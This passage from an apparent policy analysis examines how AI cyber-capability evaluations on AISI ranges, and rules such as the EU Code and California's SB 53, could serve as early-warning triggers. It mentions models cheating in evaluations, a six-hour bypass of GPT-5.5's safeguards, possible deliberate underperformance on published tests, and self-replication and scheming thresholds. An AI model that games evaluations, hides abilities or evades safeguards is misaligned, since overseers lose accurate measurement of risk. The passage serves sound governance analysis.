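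### The budget changes the curve

AISI plots steps completed against tokens used, so a reader can see what a model would have scored with a smaller budget. Mythos Preview's curve was still rising at the 100-million-token limit.

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much such limits matter on seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity. Larger budgets helped substantially on several, and newer models usually gained more from them. A fixed low budget can therefore hide more of a model's ability with each generation. This is a serious problem for an early-warning trigger, because testers would most underestimate the newest model, which they most need to measure accurately.

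The researchers recommend reporting results across a range of budgets and comparing model generations at the same budget. Low-budget results show what a poorly funded attacker could do, and high-budget results show what a well-funded one could do. The researchers deliberately used simple methods, so even their high-budget results are a lower bound on capability.

The cost of a long attempt need not deter an attacker. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at about $85 for 100 million tokens with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. The main obstacle for testers is repeating long attempts enough times. For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, AISI made 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens but only five with up to 100 million, so the results above 10 million tokens are less certain.

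Early progress in an attempt can also mislead. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify, used slightly fewer tokens on average to reach step 7 than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A trigger based on how quickly models completed the first few steps would have ranked it among the most dangerous.

AISI points out that a curve like this doesn't show why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step, or it may have been unable to sustain a long plan. The difference affects how much warning remains, since better supporting software might fix a planning problem without any new training. Testers could help separate the two explanations by starting the model at the step where it got stuck. If it still failed, it probably lacked the skill for that step.

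### Cooling Tower and the location of failure

"Cooling Tower" is a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Reporting only a score of zero would have suggested that conclusion.

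GPT-5.5 also failed every attempt, which monkfrom.earth attributed to unfamiliar industrial protocols. That may be right, but the Mythos Preview result shows why testers need to know which step stopped a model before they accept such an explanation. A model stopped by an ordinary computing problem may be much closer to being able to attack industrial equipment than its score suggests.

A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It was the first model to complete both ranges. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That increase alone is weak evidence of improvement. If two equally capable models each made ten attempts and finished nine between them, their totals would differ by three or more over a third of the time. The success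 on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

The two versions had the same name, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic gave the newer one to its partners. Anyone who relied on AISI's first report would have underestimated the model those partners were using.

Cooling Tower is also a coarser measure than The Last Ones. Each of its seven steps is worth 14 percentage points, so a model can improve a lot at a difficult step before its score changes.

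### Zero Energy has no steps to count

By the summer of 2026, The Last Ones was becoming too easy to give warning of anything new, so AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", took five months to design, build and secure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes it as a fictional research company with three separately administered groups of Windows accounts and machines: corporate, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors for malicious activity.

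AISI gave each agent no hints and one objective, which was to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research network. An attacker can use this scrambled form to log in. The designers planned no route to this goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design, and the review found no complete path to the goal, according to a second-hand report in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

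AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. A model OpenAI released in July never solved the range, while one it declared Critical on 1 September almost always did.

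AISI announced that Sol failed every attempt, but neither the announcement nor the news coverage includes how far it got. Readers can't tell whether Sol stalled at the start or came within one move of the password. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro had the same weakness.

Scoring partial progress is harder on Zero Energy because it has no known attack route, so nobody can list the steps in advance. The steps of The Last Ones come from the route its designers planted. A score of zero is also less informative on Zero Energy. Testers know that the attack in The Last Ones is possible, but if every model fails at Zero Energy, the models may be too weak or the network may be secure, and testers can't tell which until a model succeeds.

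Testers could still score conditions that matter whichever route an agent takes, such as obtaining a first working password, controlling a machine in the corporate group, or reaching the management group. They could choose these conditions before the first run. An agent might skip some of them on its way to the goal, so missing one would be weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Reaching several would still show that it had come close to finishing.

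Zero Energy isn't scored by steps, but it tests something closer to a real attack. The two Astra models had to form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Time and cost can also still show progress after the success rate reaches 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, at about two fifths of the cost. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its successes would have counted as failures under a cap of 50 million.

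### A setup error and an empty security desk

The agents began Zero Energy from a better position than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, although they still had no passwords.

An error like this does more damage to a test with a single objective. If an agent had skipped the first four steps of The Last Ones, AISI could have discounted those steps and kept the other 28. Zero Energy produces only one result, so the error affects all of it. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test agents from two positions, one outside the network and one inside it. That will restore a little partial scoring, because a model that succeeds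 only from the inside will have done part of the attack.

The error also raises the question of which routes should count. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a range has a planted route, testers can compare the agent's path with it. Otherwise, they have to read the record and decide whether the agent showed an ability that would work elsewhere or exploited a fault in the test. Finding and using a badly configured router is a realistic skill, so the Astra results remain strong evidence about attacks from inside a network, though they are weaker evidence about getting into one.

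The simulated network had automated protection but no security team or incident response, so the test doesn't measure whether a model could avoid being caught. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Other conditions made the results an underestimate. AISI gave the agents no human guidance, and it thinks better supporting software or larger budgets could improve the results. It also disabled the models' own cyber safeguards, as a test of capability requires.

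### What AISI failed to foresee

AISI had better data on partial progress than any outsider, but it still underestimated how soon a model would solve its Zero Energy range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to do so. AISI had also raised its forecasts of cyber progress repeatedly during the year, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, and models exceeded the raised forecasts too.

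By July, Sol usually finished The Last Ones and had come close to finishing a 23-step range. But neither result showed how a model would do on a network with stronger defences and no planted route, where it would need to do original research as well as persist. Step counts on an old range can show that models are close to completing it, but they are much less useful for predicting results on a new range that requires a different skill.

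Zero Energy could not have given a warning either. AISI told reporters that a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A range can work as an early-warning test only if testers have it ready while models still fail it, and this one took almost half a year to build. At AISI's February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, models would roughly double in ability in that time. AISI would need to start building each range when models have solved perhaps half of the previous one.

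### Replication and the wider trend

AISI has also used component tasks to track autonomous replication, the ability that ARC Evals studied in 2023. AISI's RepliBench, published in spring 2025, divides replication into separate tasks so that testers can detect emerging abilities before a model can copy itself from start to finish. These tasks are safer to run than a full attempt, but they have the usual weakness of component tasks.

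AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together two years of its testing. AISI had found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, though only in tightly controlled experiments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. No model it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour of this kind, but AISI still argued for tracking these abilities early. It was right to do so, because a trigger for replication should depend on whether a model can replicate, and a developer that waited for a spontaneous attempt would have no buffer left.

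The cyber figures in the Trends Report were easier to interpret. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that models' success on apprentice-level tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. The department also said that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. This is hard to reconcile with the laboratory trial that CSIS describes, which found no significant benefit. The two findings may concern different tasks, and helping someone with one procedure is a much smaller achievement than helping them complete a whole project.

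### Dating a model by how far it gets

Step counts have been most useful for comparing models that all fail. In 2026 AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to see how far open-weight models lagged behind the best closed ones. Neither was close to finishing The Last Ones on average, so completion rates would have been little help. By average steps completed, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell below Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older.

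GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on the narrow tasks. AISI gives those tasks more weight because it has dozens of them and only a few ranges. It put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Once a closed model shows a dangerous ability, defenders have roughly that long before a similar model may be available without enforceable safeguards. AISI cautions that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps in capability, such as those made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

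The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with AISI in late 2024. In July 2026 the two bodies published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release the weights. Their main finding was that it trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability. Such a ranking helps officials see who is ahead, but it is less useful as an early warning than a step count, because a model can trail the leaders and still be dangerous.

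### Who acts on the results

AISI and CAISI publish their findings, and others decide whether those findings are alarming. AISI's reports on Mythos Preview and on open-weight models set no number of steps at which a response is required, so they contain no trigger in the sense used here. The government also said that it did not intend the Trends Report to make policy recommendations.

Developers treat the results as one piece of evidence among many. AISI found GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview about equally capable on The Last Ones, but Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview while OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that companies have no obligation to listen to government testers. AISI had found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours and could not properly verify OpenAI's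 final fix before release.

OpenAI included AISI's range results in its case for rating Sol High rather than Critical. For Astra, AISI's Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating, but they came three months after OpenAI announced it. They gave the public independent confirmation, which is valuable when a company otherwise grades its own models, but they were too late to serve as a warning.

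Defenders have benefited more from partial progress. In spring 2026, before AISI reported that any model had finished The Last Ones, AISI and the NCSC published advice on using AI for defence. AISI introduced the advice in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* by citing its finding that agents were making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios. After the April results, AISI urged organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs.

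Acting on an imprecise signal makes sense here, because most of these measures are worth taking even if the forecast is wrong.

The NCSC's response to Zero Energy was more urgent. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies unaided.

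Haigh also used AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag, by then four to six months, to give defenders a rough deadline, saying that open models with abilities like Astra's would probably arrive during 2027.

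## What must a developer do when a warning is reached?

AISI can show that a model is close to completing an attack, but it can't make the developer respond. A developer whose model reaches a trigger can test the model further, introduce safeguards sooner, pause, tell a government, or move the trigger. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 now limit that choice.

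| Response | Companies that signed the EU Code | Large developers under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | Must test more when light tests, monitoring or incidents call for it | Must do what their own framework promises |
| Earlier safeguards | Must act if a risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be | Must do what their own framework promises |
| Pause | Must not continue development, release or use while a risk is unacceptable | Must do what their own framework promises |
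| Notice to government | Must send frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office | Must send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Moved trigger | Must log changes to the framework, with reasons, and send the AI Office the new version | Must publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days |

Neither set of rules gives a score at which any of these duties begins. The company chooses the score and often decides whether a model has reached it. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 were largely its own decision.

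### What the EU Code asks for

The Code's safety chapter covers only providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text.

The Code calls capability thresholds "systemic risk tiers". For each major risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, a company must define measurable tiers in terms of what a model can do. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no cyber level above Critical, which Astra reached in September 2026, so OpenAI needs a higher tier in that framework or in its separate document on EU requirements.

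When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin, which does the same job as a safety buffer. The margin has to allow for three things:

- capabilities that improve after the test
- tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability
- safeguards that attackers get around

The buffer formula used earlier covers the first two but not the third. A company that expects people to break its safeguards should set its trigger even lower. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size.

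Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. Anthropic's "observe or expect" clause for AI research has no time limit, and such an estimate would supply one.

The Code also uses the term "trigger points", but for occasions for testing rather than scores. Companies choose them in advance, for example by time, training compute or stage of development, and run light, often automated tests at each one. They run a full assessment before release. They must also update the report on their most capable public models at least every six months unless, for example, a model hasn't changed or a better one is due within a month.

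A company must act before proceeding if a risk is unacceptable or if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the risk soon will be. It must then withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. This is the most important requirement for early warning. Reaching a well-chosen trigger is good evidence that a model's risk will soon be unacceptable, so the requirement comes close to obliging companies to act on early warnings. It is weakened, however, because each company sets its own test for acceptable risk.

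### How far the Code binds

Signing the code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

The EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code, applies to companies whether or not they sign the Code. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but its drafters caution that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way.

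The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A signatory that ignored its own tiers would lose its easiest defence under the Act, even though the Code itself is not a statute.

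Companies must also give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports, unredacted except where national security laws require otherwise, while the public gets summaries where necessary. The reports must include the safety margins, the conditions under which the company's argument for safety would fail, and an outline of how its models may change over the next six months of development. If companies do this properly, the AI Office could check many of the safety margins that outsiders can't.

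Some frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider going further than it otherwise would if a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances and need appropriate safeguards. Without that limit, if one company ignored a warning, every other company could cite that as a reason to do the same.

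### What California requires

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards and use outside testers. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

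The thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so the law allows an early-warning trigger but doesn't require one. It requires a company to keep its promises but doesn't decide what they should be. A company that writes "we will start a full assessment within two weeks of this score" must then do so. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague wording such as "we may consider further steps", which commits the company to very little.

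The rule on changes has a similar gap. A company must publish and justify any material modification to its framework. But if the score that sets off an alert is in an internal document, the company could probably change that score without modifying the framework.

Reaching a trigger doesn't count as a "critical safety incident" either, so the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents doesn't apply. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that campaigners want a lower threshold that would cover the summer's hacking incidents. New York and Illinois have similar laws.

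The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, that is 0.2% of annual revenue.

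California may go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for the state, rather than companies, to set baseline standards. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors. These are proposals, and legislators don't return until 7 December.

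### Writing a trigger down

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company could turn the EU's requirements into specific promises. METR doesn't offer it as an ideal policy and warns that the safeguards the draft lists may not be sufficient.

The draft sets a cyber tier that begins when a model can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive tasks that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. To release it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants access to its advanced cyber abilities, and monitor for misuse.

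The biological tier works differently, because no one can say what score makes a model dangerous. METR's draft instead compares a new model with the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each treated as possibly past the biological threshold in 2025. If the new model does about as well on similar proxy tests, it is presumed to have reached the tier unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, suggests otherwise.

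In its November 2025 revision, METR added a list of occasions for light testing. These include every doubling of effective compute, the end of each later training phase, and the moments before a model gets new tools or more staff get access to it. Anthropic's old rule set the compute threshold for testing at a fourfold increase.

The eight-hour tier marks the danger level, so a company would still need a trigger below it. On the assumptions of the earlier worked example, with AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, the trigger sits at 21% of the tier, or about 1 hour 40 minutes. The company could write:

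*When a model solves, with 50% reliability, cyber tasks that take an expert 1 hour 40 minutes, we will begin a full assessment within two weeks, start the security work for the eight-hour tier, and inform the AI Office.*

An outsider with access to the tasks could check whether the company had kept each part of that promise.

The draft also shows how quickly such numbers become outdated. METR published the eight-hour tier in August 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview could solve all of AISI's cyber tasks of that length or longer. A company that adopted the tier would have needed a new one within about eight months.

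### Yellow lines and leading indicators

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework that sets a red line at intolerable risk and a yellow line below it as an explicit early warning. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The developer suspends development or deployment if the model crosses the red line.

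The laboratory tested recent models from several companies against these lines and found that none had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models had crossed it for self-replication or for deception and scheming, and most models had crossed it for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

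Testing many companies' models against the same lines is useful because Google's alerts, Anthropic's checkpoints and OpenAI's pass marks can't be compared directly. But the persuasion result shows that when a trigger is set so low that most models reach it, it doesn't identify the ones closest to danger. The cyber result stopped being reassuring within nine months, when Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack.

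Microsoft's 2025 framework uses "leading indicators", which are benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. Microsoft regards these abilities as precursors to dangerous ones, and examines a model more deeply if it does well on the benchmarks. This takes little effort and avoids spending months on weak models, but it can't rank the strongest ones, because nearly all of them will do well enough to need the deeper examination.

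Microsoft also has a formal step below its danger level. At its Medium cyber level, a model partly automates separate tasks, such as identifying targets and planning against them, but not the attack itself. This level describes partial progress in words, much like the Medium level that OpenAI abolished in 2025.

### How the industry judges cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the thresholds of six large developers side by side. Most are versions of two ideas: a model becomes dangerous when it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or when it can carry out whole attacks by itself.

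Companies define their thresholds differently, so a model can reach one company's threshold and stay below another's. Meta's first threshold is the automated takeover of a company-sized network protected by best practice. Microsoft's High level is meaningful help to people of low to medium skill in carrying out highly disruptive attacks. A model that solved nearly every component task but could never finish an attack might reach Microsoft's threshold but not Meta's.

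The Forum acknowledges that members have to use judgement about what counts as "significant" help, and that there is limited agreement on what counts as a well-defended target. It recommends deciding on the combined evidence from several tests, since one result will rarely be conclusive, but accepts that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

It does list five abilities that may be strong indicators that a model has reached a threshold:

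- planning an attack
- finding a previously unknown flaw
- developing complex malware
- gaining higher privileges inside a system
- carrying out an autonomous attack on a hardened target

The first four are forms of partial progress that a trigger could use. To turn the list into triggers, members would have to agree on a test and a passing score for each ability, and on how many of the five should set off a response. The Forum specifies none of these. Developers also give their agents different tools and prompts in testing, so the same benchmark score may reflect different levels of ability at two companies.

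### Companies set, judge and move their own triggers

Critics have made similar complaints since the first frameworks appeared. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, groups them into complaints that frameworks are too vague, too narrow and too hard for outsiders to verify. Reasonable people could disagree, for example, about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction. The British government had recommended thresholds clear enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

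Most of the triggers in use don't meet that standard. Google didn't publish the score that set off its cyber alert, and it recalibrated its biological alert after a model had reached it. Anthropic withdrew its sixfold buffer, and OpenAI publishes some pass marks but not others. Each company may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't verify that.

Independent auditors would help with part of this. In September 2026, California passed two laws that set up a framework for auditing AI systems and a register of auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes one of the sponsors, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who said industry could not be left to "simply grade its own homework".

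But auditors depend on developers for work too. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that this puts auditors under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports his testimony and a proposed remedy, under which state officials would consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting developers hire them.

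Even an independent auditor can't confirm that a company should have raised an alarm unless the framework sets a score that requires one. Without that score, the auditor can still confirm that the company ran its tests and held its meetings.

### The case against fixed numbers

Developers make the serious objection that tests saturate, and a trigger based on a saturated test becomes useless. OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag exercises, Google's hard cyber challenges were nearly saturated within a year, and METR's eight-hour tier lasted about eight months. A law that set a threshold on any of these tests would have been out of date before most companies finished complying.

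When tests are published, models may also learn the answers from public material, which raises their scores without making them more dangerous. A company that wanted to avoid a warning could instead train a model to do badly on the published tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact.

Both problems are real, but they support narrower conclusions than developers sometimes draw. Numbers go stale, which is a reason to replace them regularly rather than to have none. When a company changes a test, it can publish the same model's results on both versions. Training to the test is a reason to keep the tasks secret, but the company can still publish the pass mark, the number of attempts and the computing budget.

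If even the pass mark is too sensitive to publish, a company could give it to the AI Office before testing begins. The Code already requires companies to give the Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of adopting it. The public still wouldn't see the pass mark, but the company could no longer choose it after seeing the result.

A single score can be wrong in either direction, so judgement is still necessary, but it should come after the warning. A company can be required to investigate whenever a score reaches a fixed threshold, and experts can then decide what the result means.

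### A shared list of precursors

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has proposed that all companies watch for the same early signs. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) starts from "precursory capabilities", the skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. It proposes sorting the precursors for each danger into zones by how close they are to that danger.

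A developer would tell a government institute such as AISI as soon as its own tests found a precursor, before releasing the model. The institute would protect the information more strictly as a model moved through the zones, and would alert its counterparts in other countries. In 2024 governments often learned of such findings much later. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May and published its system card in August.

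Pistillo's 2025 paper proposes using the list as a standard set of triggers. Companies would adopt it in place of their own thresholds and commit in advance to a response for each precursor. If a model plausibly had one, the company would have to make a safety case. If the company could not make that case, it would pause development or deployment.

If a model can't carry out an attack without skill A, it can't gain the ability to attack before it gains skill A, so a good test for A can't give its warning too late. The test can still give very little notice if the model gains both in the same round of training.

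Showing that a skill is necessary is difficult because agents can succeed by routes that testers haven't listed, as Højmark and colleagues found. A list of precursors is therefore safer to use for raising warnings than for ruling out danger.

Pistillo accepts that experts may disagree about the list and that models may change faster than the list does. An international standard typically takes about three years, during which cyber capability would grow about 200-fold at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time. He proposes starting with whatever experts already agree on, first through the Frontier Model Forum, and leaving the formal standard for later. The Forum's five cyber indicators could serve as a first draft. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) has begun similar work on common risk tiers and favours tying them to numerical estimates of harm where possible.

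If a shared list had included building a component of an attack on well-defended software, GPT-5.6 Sol's results would have obliged OpenAI to notify AISI or its American counterpart before releasing the model. Google and Anthropic would have had to report the same result if they found it in their own models, and governments could have seen whether one company or all three were close to the dangerous capability.
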